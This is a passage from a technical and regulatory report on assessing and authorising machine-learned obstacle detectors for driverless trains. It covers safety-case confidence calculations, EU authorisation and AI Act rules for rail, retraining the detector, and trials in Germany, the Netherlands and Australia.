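The other main objection is that experts choose the thresholds. If they choose them after seeing the results, almost any detector can pass. Zeller and Schnitzer respond that a mixed team of experts should decide, since nobody can calculate the right values.

Conventional standards also rest on judgement, since a committee decided which techniques EN 50716 recommends at each level. Those decisions were made once for everyone, but each learned detector needs its own. Röhrig observes that assessment therefore shifts from checking conformity with rules towards expert opinion, which depends strongly on the assessor's knowledge. Two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same train. Recording each threshold and the reasons for it before testing would prevent the team from adjusting the threshold to fit the result, though choosing it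 would still require judgement.

Thomas and Conrad recommend stating the doubt openly. Many claims in such a safety case are not simply true or false, so engineers should estimate how much confidence each one deserves and use these estimates to judge the whole argument and decide what to improve. For ways to do this, Thomas and Conrad cite Burton and Herd (2023) and Idmessaoud and colleagues (2024).

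A simple calculation shows why confidence matters in a long argument. If a team is 95% confident that it has dealt with each of the 21 concerns that safe.trAIn considered relevant, and the doubts are independent, its confidence that it has dealt with all of them is

0.95²¹ ≈ 34%

Reaching 95% confidence overall would require about 99.8% confidence for each concern. The 34% figure is not the probability that the train is safe, because real doubts are not independent and one mistaken claim does not necessarily make a train dangerous. Even so, an argument that depends on many claims can be unconvincing when each claim is only fairly convincing.

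It is often more useful to estimate what happens if a claim is wrong. For example, a detector may miss 0.8% of people if the test scenes represent the line well, but 10% if they do not. If the team is 90% confident that they do, the expected miss rate is

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.7%

This figure exceeds the 1% target. Improving the network until it missed nobody in the test scenes would only bring the figure down to 1%, if the 10% stayed the same. Raising confidence in the test scenes to 98% would also bring it down to 1%, without changing the network. The team should therefore spend its money on recordings from the line before it trains another version.

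The 90% and 10% are also expert judgements, but an assessor can change them and repeat the calculation. If the miss rate in the bad case were 5%, the expected rate would be about 1.2%, so the team would still need better evidence about the line.

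## Authorisation, updates and what has run so far

European authorities authorise whole vehicles, not their components, so a convincing safety case alone cannot put a detector into service. The manufacturer submits the safety case as part of an application for the complete train.

### From application to authorisation

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a driverless regional train on a German branch line. It first lists the rules that apply. Most are in the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), the European Union's detailed requirements for trains and tracks, and national rules fill some of the gaps. The manufacturer can also discuss its plans with the authority before applying. This is well worth doing for a learned detector, because no recognised code of practice specifies what evidence is enough.

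Independent bodies then check the design. A notified body checks the train against the TSIs and a designated body checks it against national rules, but both contain few requirements that a learned detector can be checked against. Most of the work of assessing the detector therefore falls to the assessment body, which examines the risk management and the safety case.

The manufacturer submits the file through the One-Stop Shop, the online portal of the European Union Agency for Railways. If the train will also run in the Netherlands, the Agency consults the authorities of both countries before deciding. The deciding authority has one month to check that the file is complete and up to four months to decide once it has all the relevant information.

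The work before the application takes far longer. UNIFE (2025), which represents Europe's rail suppliers, says it can take up to seven years from signing a contract to authorising a new type of vehicle. According to EU Reporter's *EU railways* (2025), an evaluation of the Agency found that its resources had not grown as fast as its responsibilities, and that authorisation could be complex and burdensome.

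A successful application gives the manufacturer an authorisation for a type of vehicle, so later trains of the same design do not need a full new assessment. The authorisation also specifies an area of use, which currently concerns technical compatibility with particular networks. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French rail safety authority, EPSF, suggests that for learned systems the area of use may also have to include limits on speed, light and weather. The limits of the operational design domain (ODD) would then become conditions of the authorisation, and a company that ran the train in fog that the ODD excludes would be breaking them.

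Before the train carries passengers, the railway company must still check that it is compatible with the route and add its risks to the company's own safety management. For a driverless train, that includes keeping the digital map up to date and training control-centre staff.

### What regulators want from a learned detector

The EPSF paper is the most detailed statement from a European safety authority. Boucault and colleagues want a learned system to be certifiable, auditable and reproducible, and derive four requirements. The table gives examples of how these requirements apply to obstacle detection.

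| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate a level of accuracy for a stated area of use | The detector misses at most 1% of people by day at up to 40 km/h |
| Monitor the accuracy over time | Engineers check whether an ageing camera causes more misses |
| Make the system's actions reproducible after an accident | Investigators can run the same network on the same images |
| Give staff the skills and tools to examine the output | An operator can judge whether a reported obstacle is real |

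Which detection errors matter depends on how the train reacts. Boucault and colleagues give the example of a detector that can report a clear track, smoke, or an obstacle (a person, animal, tree or rock). The train brakes for any obstacle but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed if there is smoke, to reduce the risk from a fire. Mistaking a tree for a rock would do no harm, but mistaking a person for smoke would make the train accelerate towards them. An assessor therefore cannot judge the detector without knowing how the rest of the train uses its output.

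EPSF does not expect a formal proof of accuracy. Boucault and colleagues find such a proof hard to envisage with current technology, so they assume that part of the demonstration will be statistical. They leave open how many tests would be enough and how an applicant could show that the training data represent the area of use.

Reproducing an accident also requires a lot of storage. A two-megapixel colour camera taking ten images a second produces about 216 GB of uncompressed data an hour, or 1.6 TB in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Compression reduces this but alters the pixels, and even a small change can affect what a network detects. Boucault and colleagues ask whether trains should record raw sensor data, partly processed data or the exact input to the algorithm. The exact input is the safest choice for rerunning the network, although raw data would also help investigators find faults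 in the processing that produced that input.

They also ask whether developers must freeze the network before it enters service. Freezing makes it much easier to reproduce the network's behaviour in an accident. If each train kept learning, investigators would have to recover the parameters the train was using at the time, and the tests before approval would have covered a different network.

Britain's position is less specific. In May 2026, the Office of Rail and Road, the British regulator, promised to clarify the safety risks and its expectations by the end of September (*Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI*, 2026). It also plans to learn from trials of AI in real railway operations (*Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026*, 2026). Railway Pro's *The UK is laying the groundwork for AI in the rail sector* reports that the regulator may set up a sandbox, which lets companies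 test a system for a limited time under supervision. The uses mentioned in the article include asset management, train scheduling and network operations. Experience with these would help only a little with obstacle detection, because a bad timetable is much easier to correct than a failure to detect a person.

Germany's safety authority, the Federal Railway Authority, does not appear to have published a position on machine-learned obstacle detection. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research has instead funded preparatory work. *Definition von ATO-Betriebsbereichen als Grundlage von Testszenarien* (Fach, Zöllner and Schwencke, 2026) describes operating domains for automated trains as a basis for test scenarios, taking account of how much each domain complicates development, testing and approval. Agreed domains would let several manufacturers test against the same conditions, but would not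 set an acceptable rate of missed obstacles.

European specifications are also incomplete. A Europe's Rail team analysed the safety of automated driving and identified requirements that designers still had to add to the system specification. The team did not know whether anyone had planned this work or set aside staff for it.

### How the EU AI Act applies to trains

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. For a main-line train, the high-risk classification is correct, but the requirements do not apply directly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also class many railway applications as high-risk, but write that this brings strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. Hochschule Düsseldorf, a university that took part in safe.trAIn, similarly says that safety-critical AI must meet the Act's high standards for data quality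 and robustness.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an AI system that prevents train collisions as an example of a safety component. A train also needs independent assessment, so its learned obstacle detector is high-risk.

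A manufacturer could not avoid the classification by selling the detector as a convenience for drivers. Under an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system used only for non-safety aspects of assistance or automation is not a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one.

The duties under the EU AI Act depend on which section of Annex I lists the law covering the product. Products covered by Section A laws must meet the Act's requirements directly, while those covered by Section B laws remain under their own sector's law. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists the rail Interoperability Directive as item 17, in Section B.

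*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, kept this division. Only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The regulation's introduction describes these systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. A train manufacturer therefore does not have to prove to an AI authority that its detector meets the Act's rules on data or human oversight.

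Those rules can still affect trains through rail law. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 106* contains an amendment to the Interoperability Directive that has applied since 27 July 2026. The amendment requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rail rules, including TSIs, about AI safety components. The table gives examples of what this might mean.

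| Requirement in the AI Act | Possible rail rule |
|---|---|
| Data governance | Show that the training images cover the ODD |
| Record-keeping | Store the images and the detector's results |
| Human oversight | Define when the control centre can stop or restart the train |
| Accuracy and robustness | State the miss rate for each set of conditions |

The wording on human oversight will need care. A train at 40 km/h travels 111 m in ten seconds, which is about its stopping distance under the earlier assumptions. If the detector missed someone 200 m ahead, an operator who took ten seconds to examine an image and react could not reliably prevent a collision. Oversight from a control centre is useful for restarting a stopped train or withdrawing a faulty version of the detector, but not for checking each detection.

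The 2026 regulation says that sector laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course", but sets no date for rail. For machinery, which it moved from Section A to Section B, it requires the Commission to adopt corresponding rules that apply by 2 August 2028. Without a similar deadline, rail could go years without either the Act's requirements or its own version of them.

The regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. UNIFE had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause because the supporting standards were late. The delay makes little difference to main-line trains, since most of the postponed duties would not have applied to them directly. UNIFE notes that the same arrangement does not extend to metros and other urban railways, because the TSIs do not cover them, and wants the law to treat both kinds of railway alike.

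The new article on testing could be more useful to developers. It lets member states permit tests of Section B products in real conditions, under a plan that the developer agrees with the authority. A member state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission.

The Act's six-month limit, which can be extended once by another six months, is short for obstacle detection. Even with the extension, ten trains would meet only about as many obstacles as trains did in the year-long Berlin S-Bahn test, which is too few to check a 1% miss rate.

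### What happens when developers retrain the network

Suppose engineers find, after a year of service, that the detector often misses people in dark clothes at tunnel mouths. They add images of such people and retrain the network. Even a seemingly small change like this can alter every parameter, including those that helped the old network detect people elsewhere.

An update can lower the network's average miss rate and still make detection worse in some scenes. Suppose the old network missed the person in 10 of 1,000 test scenes. The new one detects the person in 6 of those 10 but misses the person in 4 scenes where the old one succeeded. Its miss rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%, yet it now endangers people whom the old network would have detected. The developers therefore have to repeat tests across the whole ODD and compare the two versions scene by scene.

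How much of the earlier evidence survives depends on whether it concerns the network or its surroundings:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of the cameras, computer and brakes | Remain valid if the equipment and its interfaces are unchanged |
| ODD and hazard analysis | Remain useful, but engineers must review them for new conditions |
| Checks of the training data | Remain valid for old images; new images and the new overall mixture need checking |
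| Miss rate and false alarm rate | Lapse, because they describe the old network |
| Evidence that two detectors fail independently | Lapses if developers retrain either one |
| Settings of a monitor that uses the network's output | Need testing again |
| Structure of the safety case | Can usually stay, with new results in place of the old ones |

Replaying recordings can make retesting much faster. If developers stage 20 encounters with a person each day, 299 encounters take 15 days and 2,995 take 150 days. If they keep the original sensor data, they can run a new network on all of it without moving a train. They still need some new runs to test the complete system, because braking changes what the cameras record next.

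Recordings lose value as independent evidence if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions. Even with fresh test scenes each time, repeated attempts can let a bad network through. Suppose a company tries ten versions that each miss slightly more than the permitted share. If each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is almost

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An assessor should therefore see the results for every version tried, including those that failed.

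Retraining does not automatically require a new authorisation. Under the Interoperability Directive, a modified train needs one if the change may reduce its overall level of safety, if certain technical parameters move outside their permitted range, or if a TSI requires it. For some smaller changes, documentation is enough. But a company can't easily rule out a reduction in safety for a retrained network until it has done most of the testing, so it could work for months before it knows whether it has to apply.

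Safety problems can require temporary measures before that work is finished. In the tunnel example, the company could keep the old network but slow every train before tunnels. If the problem affected open track, the only safe temporary measure might be to put drivers back on the trains. Slow approval can therefore prolong the risk it is meant to control, although a hurried update could introduce a worse one.

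There appears to be no public figure for the cost of re-approving a learned train detector. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that revising the ODD is expensive but give no amount. The cost would recur throughout the train's life, which UNIFE puts at more than 30 years. A manufacturer that retrained the detector once a year would have to assess about 30 versions for one fleet, and more if different operators accepted updates at different times.

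Boucault and colleagues ask whether authorities should also review a learned system's certification periodically, even if nobody has changed the system. The case for this is good because the system's surroundings change. In their example, a new housing for railway signals could cause a frozen network to make errors it did not make when it was approved. A review every few years would not catch such a change promptly, so it could only supplement continuous monitoring.

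### Driverless trains in trials and service

The table compares trials in Germany and the Netherlands with Rio Tinto's ore railway in Australia, which is in regular service.

| Train | Route and speed | On board | Role of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomatedTrain, Siemens Mireo | Test centre, up to 40 km/h | No driver | Could sound the horn or brake the train |
| AutomatedTrain, Stuttgart Class 430 | Public line, ordinary test runs | Qualified driver | Recorded results in the background |
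| Dutch stabling trial, 2025 | Shunting yard with a 20 km/h limit | Safety driver | Learned detector could request braking |
| CAF and Dutch Railways, 2023 | A few kilometres from yard to station | No passengers | No published details found |
| Rio Tinto ore trains, since 2018 | Remote mining railway | Nobody | No known reliance on a learned detector |

#### AutomatedTrain

The AutomatedTrain project ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with nine partners and about €42.6 million from the German government. It aimed to prepare trains for service and move them between depots and stations without a driver, leaving driverless running on main lines to later projects.

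The Mireo travelled without a driver from a siding to a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain*. After a command from the control centre, it prepared itself, checked its systems and set off. During the run, software compared detected objects with a digital map and could sound the horn, apply the brakes or inform the control centre. The train then returned to its siding and shut itself down. The published descriptions do not mention whether other staff were on board.

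The other train was a Class 430 from the Stuttgart S-Bahn with nearly the same hardware but different software. It collected data on the public line between Esslingen and Kirchheim. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) explains that a qualified driver controlled every run, because the train had no authorisation for driverless operation on the national network. The new equipment did not affect the train's existing authorisation, so the detector could run passively.

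Running in this shadow mode let engineers gather recordings in real weather without first getting the detector approved. But it does not test how the whole train behaves when the detector is wrong, since a false alarm, for example, is only recorded in a data file.

The project also kept AI-based algorithms out of its safety-critical paths so that railways could introduce the results sooner. The Mireo's runs are therefore good evidence that sensors, a map, automatic driving and brakes can work together, but not that an assessor would approve a learned detector to protect people on the track.

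The design also reduced the difficulty in other ways. *Umfeldwahrnehmung für fahrerlose Bereit- und Abstellfahrten* (2025) says the obstacle detection work focused on protecting people, and treats level crossings as a special case that railways can secure from the trackside. For example, a barrier with its own obstacle sensor can stop a train that is still far away. Such equipment is sensible for a depot route with a few crossings but could be expensive on a long rural line with dozens.

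TÜV Süd, the independent safety assessor, examined the project's architecture and requirements. The project had organised this work according to the first five phases of EN 50126, which run from the initial concept to dividing the requirements among the parts of the system. Later phases cover building, validating and accepting the system for service. A favourable assessment of the early phases makes a badly planned system less likely, but it does not establish how many people the finished detector misses.

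#### Trials in the Netherlands

The Dutch stabling trial that Braakman and colleagues described came closer to relying on a learned detector, because the network's results could directly trigger braking. But a safety driver could still have braked if the network missed a person.

Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, notes that Siemens was not the first to demonstrate a train leaving a yard by itself. In 2023, the Spanish manufacturer CAF and Dutch Railways ran an empty passenger train between the De Vork yard and Groningen's main station. Claij also mentions Dutch trials of self-driving freight trains in yards and on the Betuweroute, a freight line from Rotterdam to the German border.

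#### Rio Tinto's ore railway

Rio Tinto has operated driverless iron-ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2018. A loaded train carries about 28,000 tonnes, and controllers supervise it from Perth, more than 1,500 km away. This operation is the strongest evidence that trains with nobody on board can run long distances outside a sealed metro.

Rio Tinto's railway is much weaker evidence for learned obstacle detection. It crosses sparsely populated country, and the company has fitted its public level crossings with cameras. Its heavy trains also take so long to stop at normal speed that detecting a person a few hundred metres ahead would rarely prevent a collision. An applicant in Germany could cite the railway's experience with remote supervision and automatic driving, but could not rely on its low exposure to people on the track.

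Trains on a remote network can still meet obstacles. In May 2024, a driverless ore train on this network ran into stationary wagons and derailed. Removing the driver also removes a last check on the systems that keep trains apart, though it is unclear whether a driver or a detector could have stopped such a heavy train in time.

#### Remote control and RemODtrAIn

The next German project, RemODtrAIn, is the planned follow-up to the Berlin S-Bahn sensor test. According to Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection*, an operator at a depot will remotely drive an ICE 4 high-speed train over a 5G mobile network. The project will test the radio link with an older regional train in the Ore Mountains. It has 12 participants and €17 million in government support.

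The safety argument for remote driving has to cover the radio link. At 20 km/h, a train travels 5.6 m for each second that the image or the braking command is late. That is manageable in a yard if the software measures the delay and stops the train when the delay gets too long. A learned detector could help because the operator may still overlook a person in a compressed or blurred image. The detector is an aid as long as the operator remains responsible for braking, but if the railway uses it to justify fewer operators or higher speeds, the safety argument also has to cover the detector's misses.

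### Feasible is not the same as approved

The driverless runs that the AutomatedTrain partners described took place at a test centre. The project collected data on a public line with a different train, which had a driver and a passive detector. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* quotes Marc Ludwig, who heads the company's rail infrastructure business, as saying the project demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems "is feasible". However, the project has not published a miss rate that would connect the driverless runs with the data collection on the open railway.

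Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at Alstom wrote in September 2026 that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They explain that an obstacle on the rails puts lives at stake and leaves no room for errors, so obstacle detection needs a higher safety integrity level than AI can yet support. This is compatible with the Siemens account, in which Ludwig described what a research train can do rather than what railways use.

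The Dutch trial is only a partial exception to Alstom's statement, because it had a safety driver and the railway did not have to trust the detector alone. None of the trials in the table combined a public main line, an empty cab and a learned detector that people's safety depended on. A manufacturer applying for that combination today would be asking the assessor to accept it without precedent.
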